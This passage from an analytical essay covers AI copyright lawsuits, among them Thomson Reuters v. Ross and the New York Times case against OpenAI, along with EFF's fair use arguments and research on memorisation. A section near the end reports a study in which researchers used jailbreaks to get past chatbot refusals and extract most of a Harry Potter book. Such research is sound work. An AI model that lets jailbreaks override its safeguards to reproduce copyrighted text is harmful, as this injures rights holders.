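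Music publishers have since made the argument and described the loss more specifically. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, they asked Judge Eumi Lee in March 2026 to rule that Anthropic had infringed the lyrics of 499 songs, in training and in Claude's output (PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026)). Spotify divides a pool of royalties according to what people play. The publishers argue that every play of an AI-generated song therefore reduces their share, even if the song copies nothing of theirs.

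### EFF's reply on dilution

In its April 2026 brief in *Concord*, EFF argued that the relevant use was Anthropic's copying of lyrics to build a general-purpose tool, and that the publishers were wrong to focus on what other people later did with it. In the August brief in *In re Mosaic*, McSherry and Noble added that responsibility for what users do falls under separate rules, which the Supreme Court had recently read narrowly in a case about an internet provider.

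EFF can't separate training from output that completely. It relies on the conclusion in *Authors Guild*, where the judges closely examined what users could get out of Google's tool. Alsup also cared that Claude's users hadn't received infringing text.

EFF has the better argument about which losses count. McSherry and Noble described the novelist Naomi Novik, who told Congress in 2014 that she had learned her craft by writing fan fiction. Readers might buy the fantasy novels she later published instead of the books she had learned from. If that competition counted as harm, they argued, it would count against her fan fiction too. Chhabria could answer that one novelist can't flood a market. But then the same kind of competition would be harmful only when it came from a machine, and a judge would have to decide how much is too much, a decision EFF would leave to Congress.

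EFF counts a loss as harm only if customers receive the author's protected expression in the new work, while Chhabria and the Copyright Office think it's enough that the developer copied protected expression and that the copying led to the loss. The statute's wording allows Chhabria and the Copyright Office's reading, but the Roosevelt example fits EFF's better, because Google had copied the whole biography and the court still didn't count the lost sale. The precedents probably favour EFF, though none of them involved a tool that could write a book.

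EFF's lawyers also rely on history. In *EFF to Courts*, Noble and McSherry (2026) recalled that film studios once compared the video recorder to the Boston Strangler, and that portrait painters feared the camera. The video recorder is a poor comparison for AI because it couldn't make films. The camera did compete with painters, but its inventors didn't need to copy millions of paintings to build it.

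McSherry and Noble cited recent MIT research finding that the more data a model has trained on, the less any one example matters to a particular output. This makes it harder for a single songwriter to prove harm, but it also raises the question of why the developer needed her song at all. The publishers have used a similar admission against Anthropic, arguing that its claim to have no particular need for their lyrics defeats its fair use defence (PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026)).

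Judge Lee's remarks at two hearings leave it unclear how she will rule on fair use. On 21 October 2026 she seemed open to the view that training on lyrics is fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Nine days later she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the kinds of output at issue (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). She had not ruled by early November.

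### Does it matter where the books came from?

*In re Mosaic* is a suit by authors against the AI company MosaicML and its owner, Databricks. MosaicML admits downloading Books3, a collection of pirated books that Anthropic also used. The authors argue that a developer can't claim fair use unless it obtained its copies lawfully.

McSherry and Noble replied that Alsup's remarks on piracy were only dicta, and that Chhabria had taken the opposite view. Chhabria thought it circular to call a download piracy and conclude that it can't be fair use, since fair use decides whether the download was unlawful. McSherry and Noble also argued that the authors' rule would bring back a test of good faith. The Supreme Court treated good faith as part of fair use in 1985, when it ruled against a magazine that had printed parts of Gerald Ford's memoirs from a leaked manuscript. It has since grown sceptical,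 writing in *Google v. Oracle* that copyright is "not a privilege reserved for the well-behaved".

They borrowed an example from a leading treatise, in which an undercover reporter lies to get a politician's private papers. The public should still be able to read what the reporter found. But the reporter couldn't have bought those papers, while Anthropic could have bought most of its books and later bought millions.

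The good faith argument also leaves out ordinary market substitution, which EFF agrees is harm and which doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Alsup found that the pirated library had displaced sales copy for copy, because Anthropic took books it would otherwise have had to pay for. The loss per book is small, perhaps the price of one copy, but it adds up across seven million copies.

EFF has a stronger point about open datasets. Common Crawl inevitably contains some infringing pages, and researchers who use it have no practical way to find them all. A strict rule about sources could put all that research at risk. The Ninth Circuit considered a similar problem in 2007, when it found Google's image search to be fair use even though some thumbnails came from websites that had posted the pictures illegally, partly because Google had indexed those sites only incidentally. A judge could use that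 reasoning to protect people who train on Common Crawl without excusing a company that knowingly downloads a shadow library.

MosaicML's case falls between the two, since other people compiled Books3 but the books in it were pirated. Judge Charles Breyer will hear the arguments on 18 December 2026, after the court postponed an October hearing (PayAuthors' *Summary judgment hearing in the authors' Books3 suit against Databricks and MosaicML* (2026)). He also has to decide whether to accept nine amicus briefs.

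## The Ross and New York Times cases: competing products and reproduced text

Thomson Reuters sued a direct competitor, and the *New York Times* says that ChatGPT reproduces its articles. The authors who sued in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, by contrast, had little or no evidence that a model had reproduced their text for users, and the companies they sued were not publishers competing for the same readers.

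### How Ross used the headnotes

Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service, contains court decisions that anyone may copy. Its editors add headnotes, which they try to keep under 800 characters, and link each one to the passage it summarises. Ross Intelligence, a start-up founded by three University of Toronto students, wanted lawyers to be able to ask questions in plain language. It had about ten million decisions to search, none under copyright, but its program first had to learn to recognise a good answer.

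Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, described how Ross trained its tool. A contractor called LegalEase wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from court decisions, labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The drafters turned thousands of Westlaw headnotes into questions because this was easy. The "great" passages were most often those Westlaw's editors had linked to the headnote. The finished tool answered only with passages from the decisions and never showed users the headnotes.

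Thomson Reuters, which had refused to license its material to Ross, sued the start-up in 2020. Noble wrote that the case forced Ross out of business and removed a competitor that might have made the law easier to find. EFF fears a similar outcome from a permission rule, although here the obstacle was the owner's refusal to license, not the price.

### Judge Bibas changes his mind

Appeals judge Stephanos Bibas heard the case while sitting temporarily in the federal trial court in Delaware. In 2023 he left fair use to a jury, including whether the public gains more from "protecting a creator or a copier", as Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) quotes him. He then postponed the trial and asked both sides to argue the law again.

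On 11 February 2025 Bibas ruled for Thomson Reuters without a jury. According to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*, no US court had previously decided whether using works as AI training data was fair use. An expert for Ross had identified 2,830 headnotes that closely resembled the memo questions but differed from the decisions they summarised. Bibas compared the texts himself and found that for 2,243 of them no reasonable juror could deny the copying.

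Bibas decided two of the four factors for each side. The nature of the work favoured Ross because headnotes involve little creativity. The amount taken also favoured Ross because its users never received the headnotes. But he found that Ross's purpose was commercial and not transformative, since Ross wanted a legal research tool and Thomson Reuters already had one. He also decided the market factor against Ross and gave it the most weight.

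Ross relied on older cases in which companies had copied computer code as a step toward making something new. According to Skadden's summary, Bibas rejected the comparison because code is functional in a way that text is not, and because those companies had to copy code to make compatible products, whereas Ross could have written its questions another way.

Bibas counted harm to Westlaw's research business and to a possible market in which Thomson Reuters could sell its data for AI training. Judges Alsup and Chhabria later refused to count lost training fees. Bibas's point about Westlaw's business is stronger because it doesn't assume that Thomson Reuters was entitled to a training fee.

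### EFF's brief for Ross

Ross appealed to the Third Circuit. In September 2025 Noble wrote an amicus brief for EFF, two library associations, the Internet Archive and two other groups that promote public access to information. The *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2025) made two arguments that were more specific to legal publishing than EFF's general defence of AI training.

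First, EFF argued that headnotes aren't original enough for copyright. Nobody can own a court's decision, and EFF treated its holding, the point of law it decides, as a fact. Bibas had compared an editor choosing words from a decision to a sculptor cutting a figure out of marble. EFF answered that a sculpture that merely copies an existing one gets no copyright.

EFF's example was a headnote to *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the 1964 libel case. The headnote differs from the Supreme Court's sentence by only four words. Westlaw's competitor Lexis had picked out the same sentence, and 1,117 cases on Westlaw had cited it. EFF added that if there are very few ways to state a legal rule, copyright shouldn't protect any of them, because the owner would then control the rule itself. Lawyers call this the merger doctrine.

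The *Sullivan* headnote is a good argument against copyright in near-quotations, but it probably isn't one of the headnotes on which Ross lost. The court had sealed those, and EFF acknowledged that it didn't know whether its example was among them. Bibas ruled against Ross only on headnotes where Ross's question was close to Westlaw's wording and far from the court's, and a headnote that repeats the court almost word for word could hardly meet that test. EFF could still argue that identifying a holding takes no creativity, but an editor who restates a holding in new words makes more choices than the example suggests.

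EFF's second argument was that Ross's use was fair even if the headnotes had some copyright protection. EFF wanted their factual nature to play "a decisive role". Bibas had already decided this factor in Ross's favour, so EFF was asking the appeals court to give it much more weight.

### The Third Circuit's ruling

The appeals court heard the case in June 2026. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* noted that the judges seemed sceptical that a system with the same function as the original could be fair use. The court affirmed Bibas's ruling on 29 September, and Judge Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

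The court held that the headnotes had enough of a "creative spark" for copyright, contrary to EFF's first argument. It rejected fair use because Ross had used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to Thomson Reuters's and hoped to compete directly with it. Ross advertised its product against Westlaw at similar prices, its executives hoped it would be a substitute, and some law firms switched. Thomson Reuters had also trained its own AI search function on the headnotes.

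In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance accused the judges of getting the merger doctrine wrong and doing fair use a disservice. Authors Alliance represents writers who want their work widely available and often sides with EFF. Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance drew the opposite lesson in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026).

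Montgomery-Reeves noted that Ross's system was not generative AI, because it created no new expression and only returned existing text. OpenAI could use that difference to distinguish the case. ChatGPT can write a poem or correct a program, and few people would call it a copy of a newspaper business. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers still expect other litigants to test the reach of the court's reasoning almost immediately.

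The distinction doesn't fully justify EFF's narrow definition of market harm, because Ross lost even though it gave its customers none of Thomson Reuters's protected expression. A news publisher could therefore argue that an AI search product built on its reporting resembles Ross's tool, even if the product never quotes an article. OpenAI would answer that its models serve many other purposes. That argument is good for the model as a whole but weaker for a feature that answers questions about today's news.

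*Ross* is also less of a threat to small developers than Noble's account implies. The court decisions were free to copy, and the people LegalEase was already paying to write 25,000 memos could have written the questions from those decisions. That would have cost more but required no licence. A company training a language model on billions of web pages has no comparable way to avoid using copyrighted work.

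The ruling binds federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, but not the courts in New York or California that are hearing the other AI cases. Ross ordinarily has until 28 December 2026 to ask the Supreme Court to review it. No request for Supreme Court review or rehearing seems to have been reported so far. EFF doesn't appear to have published a separate response to the ruling.

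### What the Times says OpenAI did

The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Besides its claim about training, the newspaper claims that ChatGPT can reproduce its articles for users. The complaint came with 100 examples in which GPT-4, given the opening of an article, continued with long passages nearly identical to the original.

OpenAI called such reproduction a rare bug. It accused the newspaper of paying someone to "hack" its products and said the examples had taken tens of thousands of attempts. The number of attempts matters for how often readers use ChatGPT in place of a subscription, but much less for whether the articles are in the model, since a program can't produce several hundred words of a particular article by luck.

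Judge Sidney Stein ruled on the motions to dismiss in April 2025. OpenAI had asked him to dismiss only the part of the training claim about copying more than three years before the suit, and he refused. He also allowed the claim that OpenAI and Microsoft were responsible for infringement by their users, because the newspaper's examples made it plausible that users had infringed and that the companies had reason to know. He dismissed claims of unfair competition and several claims about the removal of copyright information.

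On the last point, EFF cited a similar ruling in a suit by the news site Raw Story, where another judge in the same court had found no "substantial risk" that ChatGPT would output the site's articles. Raw Story had no set of examples like the *Times*'s, so its defeat has little bearing on this case. The Supreme Court's later decision on internet providers may help OpenAI more against the claim about users, but OpenAI would still have to defend the copies that its own system makes.

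The dispute over evidence has also affected ChatGPT users who are not part of the lawsuit. In 2025 magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted, in case they contained evidence. In an EFF post that Currier (2025) shared on his blog, Noble called the order "badly misguided" and defended users' right to delete personal data. Wang later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

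Noble's concern for privacy was reasonable, especially because the order covered so many people's deleted chats. But if nobody outside OpenAI can study real conversations, a court has to rely on the company's claim that reproduction is rare. An anonymised sample seems a fairly good compromise, though people sometimes type identifying details into their chats.

### Why reproduced text is harder to defend

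EFF's defence of training is about facts and patterns, but when ChatGPT reproduces a New York Times article, the user receives the newspaper's own sentences. Someone who can get the article this way has less reason to subscribe, which is market substitution even under EFF's narrow definition.

A defender of training can treat the output as a separate use. The law professor Edward Lee does this in *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, which EFF cited in its *Ross* brief. He argues that courts must judge outputs one use at a time, and that reproduced passages may infringe. A court could then hold that training was fair and still make OpenAI pay for the articles that ChatGPT reproduced. That award would be much smaller than damages for everything in the training data, and OpenAI could reduce future claims by filtering its output.

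That position is consistent with what Walsh wrote for EFF in 2023, but it leaves a problem. If a model can write out an article, the article must be present in it in some form, so training did more than extract general patterns. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case about German song lyrics, holding that the memorised lyrics were copies inside the model. A week earlier, the High Court in London had rejected a similar argument about Getty's photographs. The two rulings conflict less than they appear to, because in the German case ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics in answer to simple prompts.

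The output doesn't have to match word for word to infringe. In October 2025 Stein allowed the book authors in the same litigation to pursue a claim over ChatGPT's summaries of George R.R. Martin's novels, because a detailed summary may take protected characters and plot. Much of a news article's value, by contrast, lies in its facts, and EFF's argument is strongest when ChatGPT repeats only those. If ChatGPT tells a user who won an election, the *Times* may lose a reader, but it has no copyright in that fact.

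### How much text can people get out of a model?

The legal scholar and computer scientist A. Feder Cooper and colleagues tested this in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). Anyone can download an open-weight model and see the probability it assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The researchers gave each model 50 tokens from a book, roughly 35 to 40 words, and calculated the chance that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this throughout each book.

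Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least a 50 percent chance of reproducing 50-token passages that together covered 42 percent of the first *Harry Potter* book. To have an even chance of getting 50 tokens right in a row, a model must give each correct token a probability of nearly 99 percent on average. An older Llama model of similar size reached only 4.4 percent for the same book, so memorisation had increased greatly between versions.

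The figures for most books were much lower. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta, the figure was 0.13 percent. This difference helps explain why Chhabria found that Llama barely reproduced the plaintiffs' books while researchers recovered large parts of *Harry Potter*. Quotations and pirated copies of famous books appear all over the web.

The study measures what a model can reproduce, not what users ask for. The researchers already had each book and used its real text as prompts. Many short matches are not the same as one long readable copy. The method also needs probabilities that companies usually hide for their commercial models.

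Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues therefore tested commercial chatbots in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). They gave each one the beginning of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. Some systems refused until the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safeguards. For the first *Harry Potter* book, they recovered these shares in long, nearly exact passages:

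| System | Share of the book | Jailbreak needed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

OpenAI can cite the last row as evidence that its safeguards worked, since GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue, but the refusal doesn't show that the rest of the book is missing from the model. The experiment tested books on four systems that are now old, so a court can't use it to determine how much of the *Times* a current version of ChatGPT would reproduce. Still, the results make it hard to argue that models memorise only a few stray sentences.

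### The motions and the Justice Department

By September 2026 the *Times* case was one of about a dozen lawsuits grouped before Stein, and both sides asked him for summary judgment. On 4 September OpenAI filed one brief for the news cases, *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), and another for the book cases (OpenAI, 2026), which included a section on its efforts to prevent text from being reproduced. Those efforts could affect the result, much as the limits on Google's snippets did in *Authors Guild v. Google*.

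The Justice Department had filed a statement of interest in the case three days earlier, which lets the government give a court its views without asking permission. The department supported a broad application of fair use to training and warned that a contrary ruling would help foreign rivals, according to Sterne Kessler's *The DOJ Chimes In on Fair Use and AI*. It also argued that restricting language models would slow science, citing an OpenAI model that had disproved a central conjecture in geometry (United States, 2026).

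That achievement shows the model's value, but not whether OpenAI needed unpaid newspaper articles to build it. The department's legal argument is more useful to EFF. According to Lowenstein's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*, the department wants courts to judge training separately from public output. The department also rejected market dilution, as Sag noted on his blog, although the Copyright Office had accepted that theory in its 2025 draft. Stein doesn't have to follow the department or the Copyright Office.

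Ross tried to use the statement in its own appeal to the Third Circuit. Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reports the publisher's reply that the statement didn't support Ross's defence. The panel ruled against Ross later that month.

Separating training from output would protect OpenAI's training even if ChatGPT sometimes reproduced an article. Sag (2026) separates them less completely in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*. He argues that training is highly transformative but that courts should measure this by outputs "under realistic conditions". That seems a better test than the department's. It would give little weight to a book that researchers recovered through thousands of prompts, but much more to articles that ordinary users could get by asking.

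### EFF's brief in the Times litigation

EFF filed its own brief on 30 October 2026. The same day, McSherry and Noble (2026) wrote in *Rewriting Copyright Law for Generative AI Would Hurt Everyone* that a ruling would also affect researchers, journalists, people with disabilities and others outside the case, even though it was easy to see these lawsuits as David against Goliath. Trendacosta doesn't appear to have commented publicly on either *Ross* or the *Times* case.

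The brief repeats EFF's *Bridgerton* argument against market dilution, which Kang (2026) quotes in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*. That argument concerns new romance novels that contain none of Julia Quinn's sentences, so it doesn't help with the *Times*'s 100 examples, in which the newspaper says ChatGPT repeats its text.

EFF filed one of 56 amicus briefs, of which Kang counted 29 for the plaintiffs, 19 for the defendants and 8 for neither side. Hendrix (2026) reported in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that the Writers Guild, whose approach to AI EFF had praised in 2023, joined a brief for the plaintiffs. The Open Markets Institute, a think tank that campaigns against monopolies, also supported the plaintiffs. Kang quotes its argument that OpenAI's unlicensed copying is itself a competition problem. EFF shares the institute's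 worry about concentrated power but reaches the opposite conclusion.

On 6 November Stein allowed the briefs to be filed, and the cases were still pending later that month. He has not yet certified the proposed class of book authors, so the case can't yet proceed on behalf of all of them. Sag writes in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation* that Stein's decision will be the first in the Second Circuit on whether training language models is fair use, and the first anywhere on news publishers' claims.
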